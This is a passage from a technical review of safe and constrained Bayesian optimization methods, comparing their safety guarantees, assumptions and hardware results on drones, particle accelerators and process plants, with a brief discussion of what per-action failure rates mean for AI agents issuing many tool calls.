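The proof starts by noting that the error is at most E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. By the slope argument behind SafeOpt's safe-set rule, the value at x′ is then at least h. Since the seed set is safe by assumption, everything LoSBO ever certifies is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

If E is 0.2 in the worked example and a trial at x = 2 gives 1.6, LoSBO certifies choices up to 3.4. The GP now only helps decide which certified choice to try next. A wrong kernel or a small β can make the search inefficient but not unsafe, so the engineer can adjust both freely, even during the search.

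On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to get started, and its final performance was 90.90%, higher than SafeOpt's with any setting in the table. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that LoSBO benefits from β = 2, which is too optimistic for a safety proof but good for exploration.

However, they again computed L from the function being optimized, which nobody can do with a real machine. So the experiment shows that LoSBO works well with a correct L, but not that engineers can supply one. The 2025 summary for control engineers suggests getting L from physical knowledge and detailed simulations. An L of 0.4 instead of 1 would mislead LoSBO just as it misled SafeOpt.

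The noise limit E can also be a problem. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so no value of E is strictly correct for it. Even if E is correct, a choice whose true margin is just above the threshold can produce a measurement below it, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Setting E to twice the largest possible error prevents these false alarms but shrinks the safe set.

LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding nearly the best reachable choice, because the proof of that guarantee relies on the GP's bounds to enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they saw none in their experiments.

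*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes using a version of LoSBO to tune a controller on a real car, an Opel Astra. The engineers first tuned one parameter from a cautious starting set, then used the results to choose a safe set for tuning all three. The first stage improved performance by 70% over the initial setting, and the second by about 28% over its own starting set. Neither stage violated a safety limit, but some falsely transmitted data points affected the optimization. Such faults matter for LoSBO because it can certify new choices from a single measurement, and a corrupted value can be off by much more than E.

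### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (*PACSBO*, 2024) object that the slope limit and the noise limit are usually unknown too. They keep the RKHS norm and try to estimate it during the search. The norm of the GP's own prediction approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly as the estimate would make the algorithm too optimistic.

PACSBO (probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization) therefore estimates the norm in two steps. First, a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms produces an estimate from the norm of the GP's prediction and how densely the trials cover the space. PACSBO then generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise, and accepts the network's estimate only if it is at least their average norm plus a statistical margin. If the estimate still fails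 this test after a set number of random functions, PACSBO multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the test required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. So the algorithm is very cautious at first and becomes less cautious as it collects data.

The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many random functions. The user sets a range for these functions' weights, which limits how large their norms can be. The assumption can fail if the range is too narrow, there are few measurements, and the true norm is very large. The user therefore still has to guess a suitable range, although they no longer have to guess the norm itself.

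Tokmak and colleagues tested the effect of underestimating the norm, using a function whose norm was 2. SafeOpt, which assumed a norm of 0.4, made an unsafe trial. PACSBO also had too narrow a weight range, but it stayed safe because its neural network still estimated the norm reasonably well. Even so, its formal guarantee no longer meant much.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption about averages with the assumption that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, the true norm would exceed the largest of 1,000 random norms only about once in 1,001 cases. Using the largest would be needlessly cautious, so the algorithm may discard up to about 75 of the highest values with the settings used in the paper.

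They also proved that the resulting search is safe, which the PACSBO paper had not done. With their settings, every trial in a run is safe with a probability of at least 89%. There is a further 1% chance that this bound doesn't hold because the random functions were unrepresentative. The result is weaker than SafeOpt's 99% guarantee with δ = 0.01, but SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a guessed norm.

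Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too low for only two. But they had built these functions in much the same way as the random functions used for the estimate, so the assumption was close to true by design. They acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced a real machine's safety function, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about that function.

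Both papers also estimate the norm separately for smaller regions around the trials. Suppose a system's state is multiplied by a setting a at every step. The state slowly shrinks towards zero at a = 0.9999 and grows without limit at a = 1.0001. This sensitivity makes the norm over the whole range huge, even if the function changes gradually wherever the algorithm is likely to go. Local norms let the algorithm explore faster where the function changes gradually.

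In simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, the 2025 algorithm improved its starting controllers without unsafe trials. SafeOpt often violated the limit when the assumed norm was low, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when it was high. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, PACSBO had no failures in 15 trials, and its successor had none in 30 iterations.

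### Sampling the noise, then the whole function

The remaining part of the confidence formula is the noise. The standard version doesn't cover heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Radar measurements and network delays can have this kind of noise. The standard version also assumes one noise level for all settings, but many machines are noisier at some settings than at others.

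*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes instead that the user can draw random samples from the noise distribution. Before each new choice, the algorithm draws samples and takes the largest error among them as a noise limit. A theorem determines how many samples it needs; with a single safety function and the paper's settings, that is 71 in the first round and 171 in the 200th. With high confidence, a new error then exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 10%. The noise limits from all rounds so far replace the second term in the formula for β. The first term stays the same, so the user still has to know the RKHS norm.

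In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new algorithm stayed safe and a standard one did not. But the comparison favored the new algorithm, because the standard one was run with a noise level R of 0.00001, while the typical size of the actual errors reached about 0.2 at the highest setting. The new algorithm also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without an unsafe trial.

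The later paper *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of sampling from the noise to the safety function itself. Its method needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. The user specifies a random process that generates possible functions, for example by adding up simple curves with random weights. The algorithm generates many such functions, adjusts each one to fit the measurements, and takes the lowest and highest values at each choice as the edges of the band.

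The number of functions needed can be large. In an example with 1,000 possible choices, the standard theorem required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of them touched the edge of the band. A refined method first generates a smaller number, counts how many touch the edge, and checks whether it generated enough. It produced a valid band from 674 functions, after generating 1,877 in total.

This approach can even handle functions that jump, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Harm might jump in this way when one character in a tool call's argument changes. The user can build jumps into the random process, and the band will then allow for them. But the guarantee assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones after they have been fitted to the data. The user must therefore know what kinds of jumps to expect and how likely they are. Tokmak and colleagues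 leave the case where the process is wrong to future work.

This method tuned a Furuta pendulum over 20 iterations without breaking either safety limit, which required the arm to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. But the guarantee is only that each trial, taken separately, is safe with a probability of at least 90%, which allows an average of up to two unsafe trials in 20. The lack of violations is weak evidence that the real risk was below 10% per trial, since 20 independent trials at that risk would all be safe about 12% of the time.

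## Methods that allow a limited number of violations

Safe BO requires strong assumptions about the constraint function because it aims to rule out all unsafe trials. Other methods allow some unsafe trials, which lets some of them start without a safe seed or reach good choices across an unsafe region, and lets one work without any smoothness assumption. Whether these benefits justify the violations depends on how much harm a violation would do.

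### Improvement multiplied by the chance of compliance

Constrained BO restricts only the final answer. Its most common rule for picking the next trial multiplies the improvement that the model expects from a choice by the probability that the choice complies with the constraint. If f is the score, g the safety margin, h the threshold and f* the best compliant score so far, the rule picks the choice with the highest value of

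EIC(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)] · P(g(x) ≥ h).

A GP predicts the score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a second GP predicts the margin with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g. The formula then becomes

EIC(x) = [(μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z)] · Φ((μ_g − h)/σ_g), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces the rule to Schonlau and colleagues in 1998. Several groups later developed it independently, including Gelbart, Snoek and Adams in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014).

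In this made-up example, the best compliant score so far is 2 and the threshold is 0.

| | Choice A | Choice B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score (standard deviation) | 2.2 (0.5) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| Predicted margin (standard deviation) | 1.2 (0.5) | −0.25 (0.5) |
| Expected improvement | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Probability of compliance | 99% | 31% |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The rule picks B, although B has a 69% chance of breaking the limit. Safe BO with β = 2 would allow only A, because the lower bound on the margin is 0.2 at A and −1.25 at B.

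If no compliant choice is known yet, f* doesn't exist. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) describes how Gelbart and colleagues handle this case: they ignore the score and try whichever choice is most likely to comply. The search therefore doesn't need a safe seed. Stenger and colleagues warn that the rule must be modified when measurements are noisy.

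Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* that, under this rule, the gap between the best answer found and the best possible one shrinks as trials accumulate. With the kernel used for the pendulum, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t trials, apart from logarithmic factors. Neither the rule nor the proof limits how many trials break the constraint or by how much, and under the rule a violation counts only as a wasted trial.

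### When a failed trial returns only "failed"

The second GP needs measurements of the margin, and a robot that falls over may not provide any. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. Engineers often give every failed trial the same bad score, but that score is hard to choose well. If it is far worse than the scores of nearby successful trials, it creates an abrupt change that a GP models poorly.

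Marco and colleagues leave failed trials out of the score model. In the constraint model, a failure means only that the true value is beyond the limit, with all such values equally likely. A success provides the measured value and means that the true value is within the limit. The model also estimates the limit, which must lie beyond the worst value measured in a successful trial.

They tested the method on Solo, a small four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current makes the voltage drop, which shuts down the motors and makes the robot crash. The algorithm tuned four gains without knowing the current limit, and ten of the 50 jumps failed. The best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning in earlier work. It used gains close to those of the failed jumps and drew about 104 amperes, while the model's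 estimate of the limit was about 112. A more cautious estimate could have kept the search away from the highest jumps.

In a simulated test with two parameters, SafeOpt made only safe trials but never left the region where it started. The new method found better choices, and 79% of its trials were safe. It steers away from failures but does not limit their number, because it assumes that a failure is "undesired but not catastrophic".

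### Spending a budget of violations

A user who can tolerate some failures may still want to limit their number. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of tuning an industrial drill to work faster, where a few settings may break a drill bit. The algorithm is given a maximum number of failures and a fixed number of trials. It adjusts the required probability that a choice will satisfy the constraints, within a range of 1% to 99%.

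After a failure, the required probability moves towards 99%. On the scale the algorithm uses, it moves about a fifth of the way if five failures remain in the budget, and all the way if only one remains. While trials succeed, it moves back towards 1%, faster when many failures remain in the budget and few trials are left. Once the budget is used up, it stays at 99%.

On a test function with six parameters and a budget of 10 failures in 100 trials, the algorithm made 90 safe trials on average. Two constrained BO methods, which had to stop when their budgets ran out, made 68 and 61, and their solutions were worse on average. But a trial with a 99% chance of being safe can still fail, so the algorithm can exceed its budget.

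A count also treats a slight violation and a severe one as equal. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO* (violation-aware Bayesian optimization), set a budget for the total cost of violations instead. The user chooses a function that gives the cost of exceeding a limit by a given amount. Each trial then has three steps:

1. VABO finds the choices whose violation cost is unlikely to exceed a set share of the remaining budget. "Unlikely" means a probability of at most ε.
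2. Among these choices, it tries the one with the highest EIC.
3. It subtracts the actual cost of the trial from the budget, and stops if the budget is overdrawn.

If the values of ε for the individual trials satisfy (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T) = 1 − δ, the algorithm completes all T trials within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 trials and δ = 5%, each ε can be about 0.26%. These probabilities come from the GP, so a wrong kernel or lengthscale can invalidate the guarantee, as it can for SafeOpt.

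Xu and colleagues tested VABO on a detailed simulation of a vapor compression system, the kind used in air conditioners. The algorithm adjusted an expansion valve and two fan speeds to reduce power consumption. The refrigerant leaving the compressor was supposed to stay below 331 kelvin, because excessive heat breaks down the oil and increases wear. Each violation counted against a budget by the square of the excess temperature. A budget of 10 allowed ten trials that were 1 kelvin too hot, or one that was about 3.2 kelvin too hot.

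With this budget, VABO reduced power by about 9% in 20 steps compared with the best safe starting point. It improved much faster than safe BO and slightly faster than constrained BO, which exceeded the same budget by more than a factor of ten. Doubling the budget to 20 helped little further. Even with a budget of 0, VABO found better settings faster than safe BO, so some of its gain came from choosing trials better rather than from being allowed to break the limit. Xu and colleagues suggest that safe BO wasted trials enlarging its safe set where this didn't help.

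The budget makes sense for this machine because a brief, slight excess does little harm. Xu and colleagues note that a large excess could cause damage even if brief.

### A chosen violation rate without smoothness assumptions

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) removes the assumption about the constraint function's shape. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, lets the user choose a violation rate α and a number of trials T. If measurements of the safety margin are noise-free, at most a fraction α of the T trials will be unsafe, for any constraint function. The algorithm still needs a safe seed.

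Online conformal prediction is a technique that widens or narrows a model's error bands according to how often the model has recently been wrong. SAFE-BOCP applies it to the β in SafeOpt's confidence band. It keeps a running number e, which starts at some value e₁ below 1 and changes after every trial:

e_new = e + η(err − a).

Here err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The constant a is slightly lower than α:

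a = (αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The algorithm then sets β so that, according to the GP, the band contains the true margin at any one choice with probability e. If e is 0.95, β is 1.96. If e is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm permits every choice whose predicted margin is at or above the threshold. If e is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm permits only the safe seed.

Suppose the user allows 10 violations in 100 trials, with η = 2 and e₁ = 0. Then a is 0.086. If the first trial is unsafe and all later trials are safe, the numbers change as follows.

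| Safe trials since the error | e | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | infinite |
| 4 | 1.14 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 11 | −0.06 | 0 |

The error confines the algorithm to the seed for five trials, after which the algorithm gradually takes more risk. The proof relies on this confinement. Once e reaches 1, the next trial is at the seed and must be safe, so e falls again. This puts an upper limit on e and, since every error adds to e, on the number of errors.

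When measurements are noisy, a second version treats a trial as unsafe if the measured margin is below a stricter threshold. The user chooses how reliable the result should be, for example a 90% probability that the violation rate stays within α. This version requires either the probability of large measurement errors or samples of the noise from which to estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the noise-free version with a GP lengthscale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a large part of a 50-trial run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below its chosen limit of 30%. With the correct kernel and norm, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed two violations, reached 84.5%. Allowing violations therefore improved the result very little when SafeOpt's assumptions held, and its main benefit was protection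 against a wrong model.

Zhang and colleagues also had both algorithms recommend 100 films to each of 10 users. They counted any rating below 4 out of 5 as a violation, so a 1 was treated the same as a 3. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, had some, while SAFE-BOCP kept to the violation rates the researchers had chosen. A user who dislikes a film loses one evening at most.

### Safety compared with an outcome nobody observes

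All these methods require knowing, at least after the fact, whether a trial was safe. In medicine, a new treatment may count as safe if the patient does no worse than under the standard treatment, but we can't observe how a patient who received the new treatment would have done under the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this problem.

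The method first trains a predictor on some of the existing data about standard care and measures its errors on the rest. It then adds a margin to each prediction, large enough that the true outcome under standard care exceeds this upper limit with probability at most ε. If higher outcomes are better, a new treatment counts as safe when its observed outcome is at least the limit minus a tolerance ω. The algorithm can fall back on standard care where it would otherwise use the safe seed.

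Because the upper limit is sometimes too low, some violations go unnoticed. The method compensates by aiming for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. For a comparison with four estimated outcomes, each with ε = 1%, the target is only about 1%.

This again requires an assumption, now about the patients rather than about smoothness. The new patients must resemble those in the existing data, or the analyst must know how to reweight the data to correct for the difference. For example, if the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the method gives more weight to the older patients in the data.

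Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, where the outcome under the standard policy can be computed, and on film ratings. The film task was to recommend less popular films without letting ratings fall too far below those of the most popular ones. The method kept violations below the chosen rate, and few of the violations it flagged were real. It often reverted to the standard policy when the tolerance was low.

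They state their guarantee as a probability for each trial. But the theorem behind it limits only the average violation rate over the run, so the probability of a violation in an individual trial can exceed α. They also warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

### When one violation cannot be repaired

If a single violation destroys the machine or deletes the only copy of a database, it matters whether a method limits the probability of failure for the whole run or only for each trial. SafeOpt's δ limits the risk for the whole run, however many trials there are, whereas a limit per trial lets the total risk grow with every trial.

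When each action has a 0.1% chance of failure, 10,000 actions produce 10 failures on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

| Failure probability per action | Chance of no failure in 100 actions | In 1,000 actions | In 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
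| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

To keep the risk of any failure in 10,000 actions at 1%, the failure probability per action has to be about one in a million. At a probability of 0.1% per action, the expected number of failures is 10. If failures cluster, for example because one wrong belief causes many of them, the chance of having none is higher, but the expected number is the same.

A violation rate that sounds strict can be useless for an agent that issues thousands of tool calls. A limit on the average rate also doesn't restrict which actions fail. If about 80 of 10,000 calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a limit of 0.1% allows 10 violations, all of which could be irreversible.

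A limit on an average can also be exceeded early in a run. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between controllers, with a budget for average discomfort. In its tests, average discomfort exceeded the budget while the algorithm was learning how each controller performed, then settled at the budget after about 600 rounds with a loose budget and 1,500 with a tighter one. This is acceptable for discomfort, since comfortable days can make up for uncomfortable ones, but an agent that deletes a database can't make up for it by behaving well later.

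Another problem with SAFE-BOCP is that it becomes more cautious only after an error. Its proof requires that a is not negative, since otherwise e would rise even while every trial is safe. The permitted number of violations, αT, must therefore be at least 1 + (1 − e₁)/η, which is 1.5 in the example above and always more than 1 because e₁ is below 1. So this proof can't guarantee a run without violations.

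An algorithm that assumes nothing about the constraint function and must never violate the constraint can only re-evaluate the points it was given as safe, whatever update rule it uses. An algorithm that is allowed violations can learn from them only if both it and the system it acts on survive them.

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a related problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with random gains and losses and must stop for good once its budget is gone. If each option, chosen forever, would be certain to exhaust the budget eventually, then so would every strategy for switching between them. Better learning therefore can't prevent ruin unless at least one option offers a chance of survival.

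VABO can account for irreparable harm if the user sets the cost of a severe violation higher than the whole budget. It then limits the chance of a severe violation to δ over the run, while still allowing mild ones. But for severe violations this amounts to safe BO and depends just as much on a correct GP.

Budgets still make sense where losses are small and recoverable, as with broken drill bits or a compressor that briefly runs slightly too hot. An agent learning how fast it can send requests to a service could have a budget for rejected requests, if it can resend them and the service doesn't lock it out. In such cases only the total loss matters, and no single error can use up the whole budget.

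## Results on robots, accelerators, process plants and automated laboratories

Most of the comparisons so far used artificial functions, whose smoothness the researchers could set or compute. On a real machine nobody knows the constraint function, and a wrong assumption about its smoothness can cause damage.

### How common safe BO is in practice

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which BO tuned a controller directly on hardware. They searched leading control and robotics journals and conferences and added papers from elsewhere, but they don't claim to have found them all. More than half, 57, use BO without extensions. Safe exploration appears in 16, unknown constraints in 10 and methods for crashed trials in five. Some papers belong to more than one of these groups.

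The review also sorts the papers by application. The 16 papers that use safe exploration include six of the 26 on laboratory demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five of the 11 on industrial machines or accelerators, so it is relatively more common in industry. None of the 17 medical papers uses it, although many are about exoskeletons and prosthetic legs that people wore during the trials. One plausible explanation is that engineers can often exclude the dangerous settings in advance, so the remaining trials can at worst waste time.

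The large majority of the 110 papers tune fewer than 10 parameters. Those that use safe BO usually choose a kernel that allows rougher functions than the pendulum's, combine it with a short lengthscale, and keep both fixed during the search. Stenger and colleagues say it isn't always clear how to find these settings for a truly unknown function, and they cite an autonomous racing study that reported violations caused by wrong settings.

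### A quadrotor and the choice of what to measure

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor whose proprietary onboard controller they could not model. Overhead cameras tracked the drone's position and orientation.

In the first experiment, the controller had two gains, one that set how hard the drone pushed towards its target and one that damped its speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a computer calculated a penalty from the distance to the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort over five seconds of flight. The permitted range for the gains was −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive values that were certain to crash the drone.

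The safe seed was a gain of −0.4 for both, with which the robot flew badly but stably. Engineers can often get such a seed from a simulation or from what they know about the robot. The only constraint was that no trial should perform much worse than the seed.

The algorithm ran 30 trials, and none broke the limit. The first few were close to the seed because the model needed data there before it could certify anything else as safe. Later trials were further apart and enlarged the safe set, and the last ones refined the best region. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Each decision took less than a second on a laptop, so the trials could continue without anyone stepping in.

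If each trial had a 2% chance of a violation, 30 independent trials would still all be safe 55% of the time. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a fixed β, which they note roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run.

The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller, again with two parameters: a time constant (lower values make the controller more aggressive) and a damping ratio. The cost function now measured only the average distance from the target. With safety still defined by performance alone, the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the seed. A controller with such a low time constant reaches the target fast and so scores well, but it also amplifies measurement noise. The drone crashed badly, which ended the experiment.

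Berkenkamp and colleagues blame the choice of constraint. In the first experiment, the cost rose if the drone flew violently, so limiting the cost also limited danger. That was not true in the second experiment, and a better GP would not have fixed it.

They then added a second constraint, requiring the drone to rotate at less than 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. The one-metre move is difficult to fly at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the typical safety margin was below 0.1. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous time constants and instead tried higher damping ratios, which allowed a slightly faster controller within the limit.

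The same two kinds of constraint kept the drone safe when it flew circles with a radius of 1 metre. Its speed rose from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, and the algorithm used results from lower speeds to find safe settings for higher ones. Above 1.8 metres per second, the drone would have strayed too far from the circle. The aggressive settings that were best at 1 metre per second became unsafe at higher speeds.

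### A drive that did better without SafeOpt

*Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes how engineers tuned a linear axis drive, a motor system that moves a load along a straight line. Before moving to the real axis, they compared two versions of SafeOpt with constrained BO, which lets trials break the limit. They tuned two controller gains and stopped every run after 50 iterations.

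Both versions of SafeOpt reached worse final objective values than constrained BO, even when they started from better initial values. When SafeOpt adjusted its model settings to the data, it also broke the limits more often than constrained BO, even though its main purpose is to avoid violations. The best gains were far from the limit, so constrained BO had little need to search near it, whereas SafeOpt tested choices at the edge of its safe set to enlarge it. Keeping the model settings fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search.

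For the real axis, the engineers chose constrained BO with additional safety measures. Their result is consistent with SafeOpt's theorem, which assumes correct confidence bounds. But it shows that expanding the safe set is itself risky when the bounds may be wrong, because errors matter most at the edge of the set. GoOSE could help in a case like this because it expands the safe set only toward points the optimizer proposes to evaluate, and here the optimizer didn't need to evaluate points at the edge.

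### Accelerators with a separate beam shutdown

A particle accelerator always loses some of its beam, and the lost particles can damage components or make them radioactive. Operators tune the magnets to keep these losses low, which takes a lot of time because simulations are rarely accurate enough to find good settings. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of safe BO on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. HIPA is a proton accelerator with an average beam power of 1.3 megawatts, and SwissFEL produces very short X-ray pulses.

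At HIPA, 224 signals can trigger an interlock, an automatic system that stops the beam when a signal exceeds its limit. Most are readings of beam loss or of the currents and temperatures of the blocks that trim the beam. The interlock works independently of the optimizer. It protects the hardware, but every stop wastes time, and many operators consider triggering it unacceptable.

Kirschner and colleagues turned each signal into a constraint by measuring its distance from its limit as a fraction of that limit. Lower signal values were safer, so the algorithm used the upper confidence bound as its pessimistic estimate. It could try a setting only if each signal's upper bound was at least 10% below the limit. Where a signal had a warning level below the level that stops the beam, they used the warning level as the limit, which left a further margin before a beam stop.

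**How the search works.** Searching the whole safe set is impractical with many magnets, so the algorithm reduces the problem to a series of short searches:

1. It tries settings within 10% of the permitted range around the current best one. There are twice as many trials as parameters, so 10 for five magnets.
2. It estimates the best setting in this neighbourhood and draws a line to it from the old one.
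3. It runs 10 trials along the line, again within 10% of the range around the current best setting, and then starts over.

The algorithm can try only certified settings in each of these steps. If the most promising setting isn't certified, the algorithm may try the closest certified one, which is similar to how GoOSE expands the safe set.

The step size is limited because the feedback systems that hold the beam steady may be unable to follow an abrupt change. The algorithm waits after every change until the beam has settled, and it waits longer after a big change. In one comparison, a version without the limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish. A step limit can trap a search at a local optimum, but Kirschner and colleagues saw no loss of performance from it.

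Small steps also make prediction easier. The lengthscale was 20% of the range, and a new trial was never more than half a lengthscale (10% of the range) from the best setting found so far. At that distance the kernel has a value of 0.83, so the model is still predicting close to its data.

Experts on the machine helped to choose ranges within which a change of less than 10% would have only a moderate effect on the signals. After the first trial, they could look at a plot of the settings that the model classified as safe. If the classification seemed too optimistic, they could shorten the lengthscale or narrow the range. The plots continued during the search, and Kirschner and colleagues found them extremely valuable. The smoothness assumption therefore came informally from operators' knowledge of the machine, without anyone calculating an RKHS norm.

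**Results at low current.** The first experiments ran at 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current, to keep losses further from their limits. The team moved five magnets away from their normal settings and recorded the result as the starting point. For comparison, they ran unconstrained BO and two standard optimizers, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES.

Nelder–Mead triggered the interlock at step 12, and BO without constraints triggered it at step 19. CMA-ES exceeded a limit at step 12 but did not stop the beam. The safe versions of BO had no reported violations and reduced the losses about as far as CMA-ES did. Some of them had no step limit, so the safe set itself seems to have helped prevent violations. But each method was run only once, on one machine, and a different starting point might have changed the order of the methods.

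The experiment with the most parameters used all 16 magnets in the beamline at full current, about 1,930 microamperes. It started from the normal operating settings, which were already close to the best. This experiment is the basis for the abstract's claim that the method tuned up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints. But it used an earlier configuration, which had no buffer and merged the 224 signals into a single constraint based on whichever signal was closest to its limit.

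The version described above completed two runs without triggering an interlock. One safe version, which searched along one magnet setting at a time, triggered an interlock, and the team stopped the run after 110 steps. CMA-ES also triggered one, and its run ended after 50 steps.

Kirschner and colleagues suggest two reasons the safe version failed. The merged constraint may have been less smooth than the GP assumed, because the maximum of many smooth signals has a corner wherever one overtakes another. Alternatively, a noisy signal may have been very close to its limit. The GP predicts the average reading, so without a buffer, a setting that is safe on average can still exceed the limit in a particular measurement. They recommend a larger buffer and a shorter lengthscale, as in the low-current experiment, but that experiment involved only five magnets.

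The interlock also stops the beam before the computer records the measurement, so these trials gave the model no data, and nobody knows how far they exceeded the limit. Marco and colleagues had the same problem with crashing robots.

**SwissFEL and the European XFEL.** At SwissFEL, the team aimed to increase the energy of the X-ray pulses while keeping losses low, because radiation gradually demagnetizes the magnets that produce the X-rays. The algorithm adjusted target values for the beam's position (ten according to the main text, 24 according to a figure caption). The team again merged the loss signals, here 16, into one constraint, and observed no losses during the runs. All three algorithms compared reached similar pulse energies, but the step-limited one kept the energy steadier on the way, which makes it better suited to tuning while scientists are using the beam.

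In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*, Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) apply safe BO to the European XFEL, another large accelerator that produces X-ray flashes. They tune the controllers of the laser system that synchronizes the machine, and they emphasize finding good settings quickly because machine time is very expensive.

The table compares the quadrotor runs of Berkenkamp and colleagues with the safe runs of Kirschner and colleagues at HIPA.

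| Run | Safe seed | What measured safety | Parameters and trials | Violations | Independent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first controller | Stable controller that flew badly | Cost of the flight, including tilt and rotation | 2 parameters, 30 trials | None | None described |
| Quadrotor, second controller | Slow controller | Average distance from the target | 2 parameters | Serious crash | None described |
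| Same, with a rotation limit | Slow controller | Distance from the target and fastest rotation | 2 parameters | None | None described |
| HIPA, low current | Recorded setting, deliberately detuned | 224 separate signals, with a 10% buffer | 5 parameters | None reported | Beam interlock |
| HIPA, full current | Normal operating setting | The signal closest to its limit, with no buffer | 16 parameters; the interrupted run had 110 trials | 1 interlock in 3 runs | Beam interlock |

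### Process plants, mostly on a computer

Chemical plants seem a natural application because an overheated reactor may not be available for another trial. Real-time optimization, which adjusts a running plant's settings as conditions change, also has to run its trials on the plant itself. But the process studies below that report numbers or comparisons used computer models.

Stricker and colleagues credit Krishnamoorthy and Doyle with a form of real-time optimization that learns both the objective and the constraints from plant measurements and is designed to satisfy the constraints throughout. The 2022 paper they cite applies the idea to insulin doses for individual patients. It adapts interior-point methods, which generally keep the search inside the permitted region by adding a penalty that grows without limit near the edge.

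Petsagkourakis and colleagues combined plant data with a less accurate process model and limited each search to a region around the current settings. According to Stricker and colleagues, this method converged faster and violated fewer constraints in a simulated photobioreactor than versions without such a region. The region serves much the same purpose as the step limit at HIPA.

*Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) compared three versions of safe BO and found a reduction in violations of about 80%. It used a computer model of a beamline at MYRRHA, a Belgian nuclear research facility that was not yet operating. The 80% figure is the one most likely to mislead, because Stricker and colleagues summarize it as the effect of applying safe BO to the tuning of an isotope separator, which sounds like a comparison with an unsafe method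 on a working facility.

The task was to set eight voltages that shape a beam of radioactive isotopes. If the beam hits a component on the way, it contaminates that component. The beamline's instruments show only whether the beam arrived, not how close it came to the wall, so the safety margin isn't measured. SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a continuous safety function, and this one switches between safe and unsafe.

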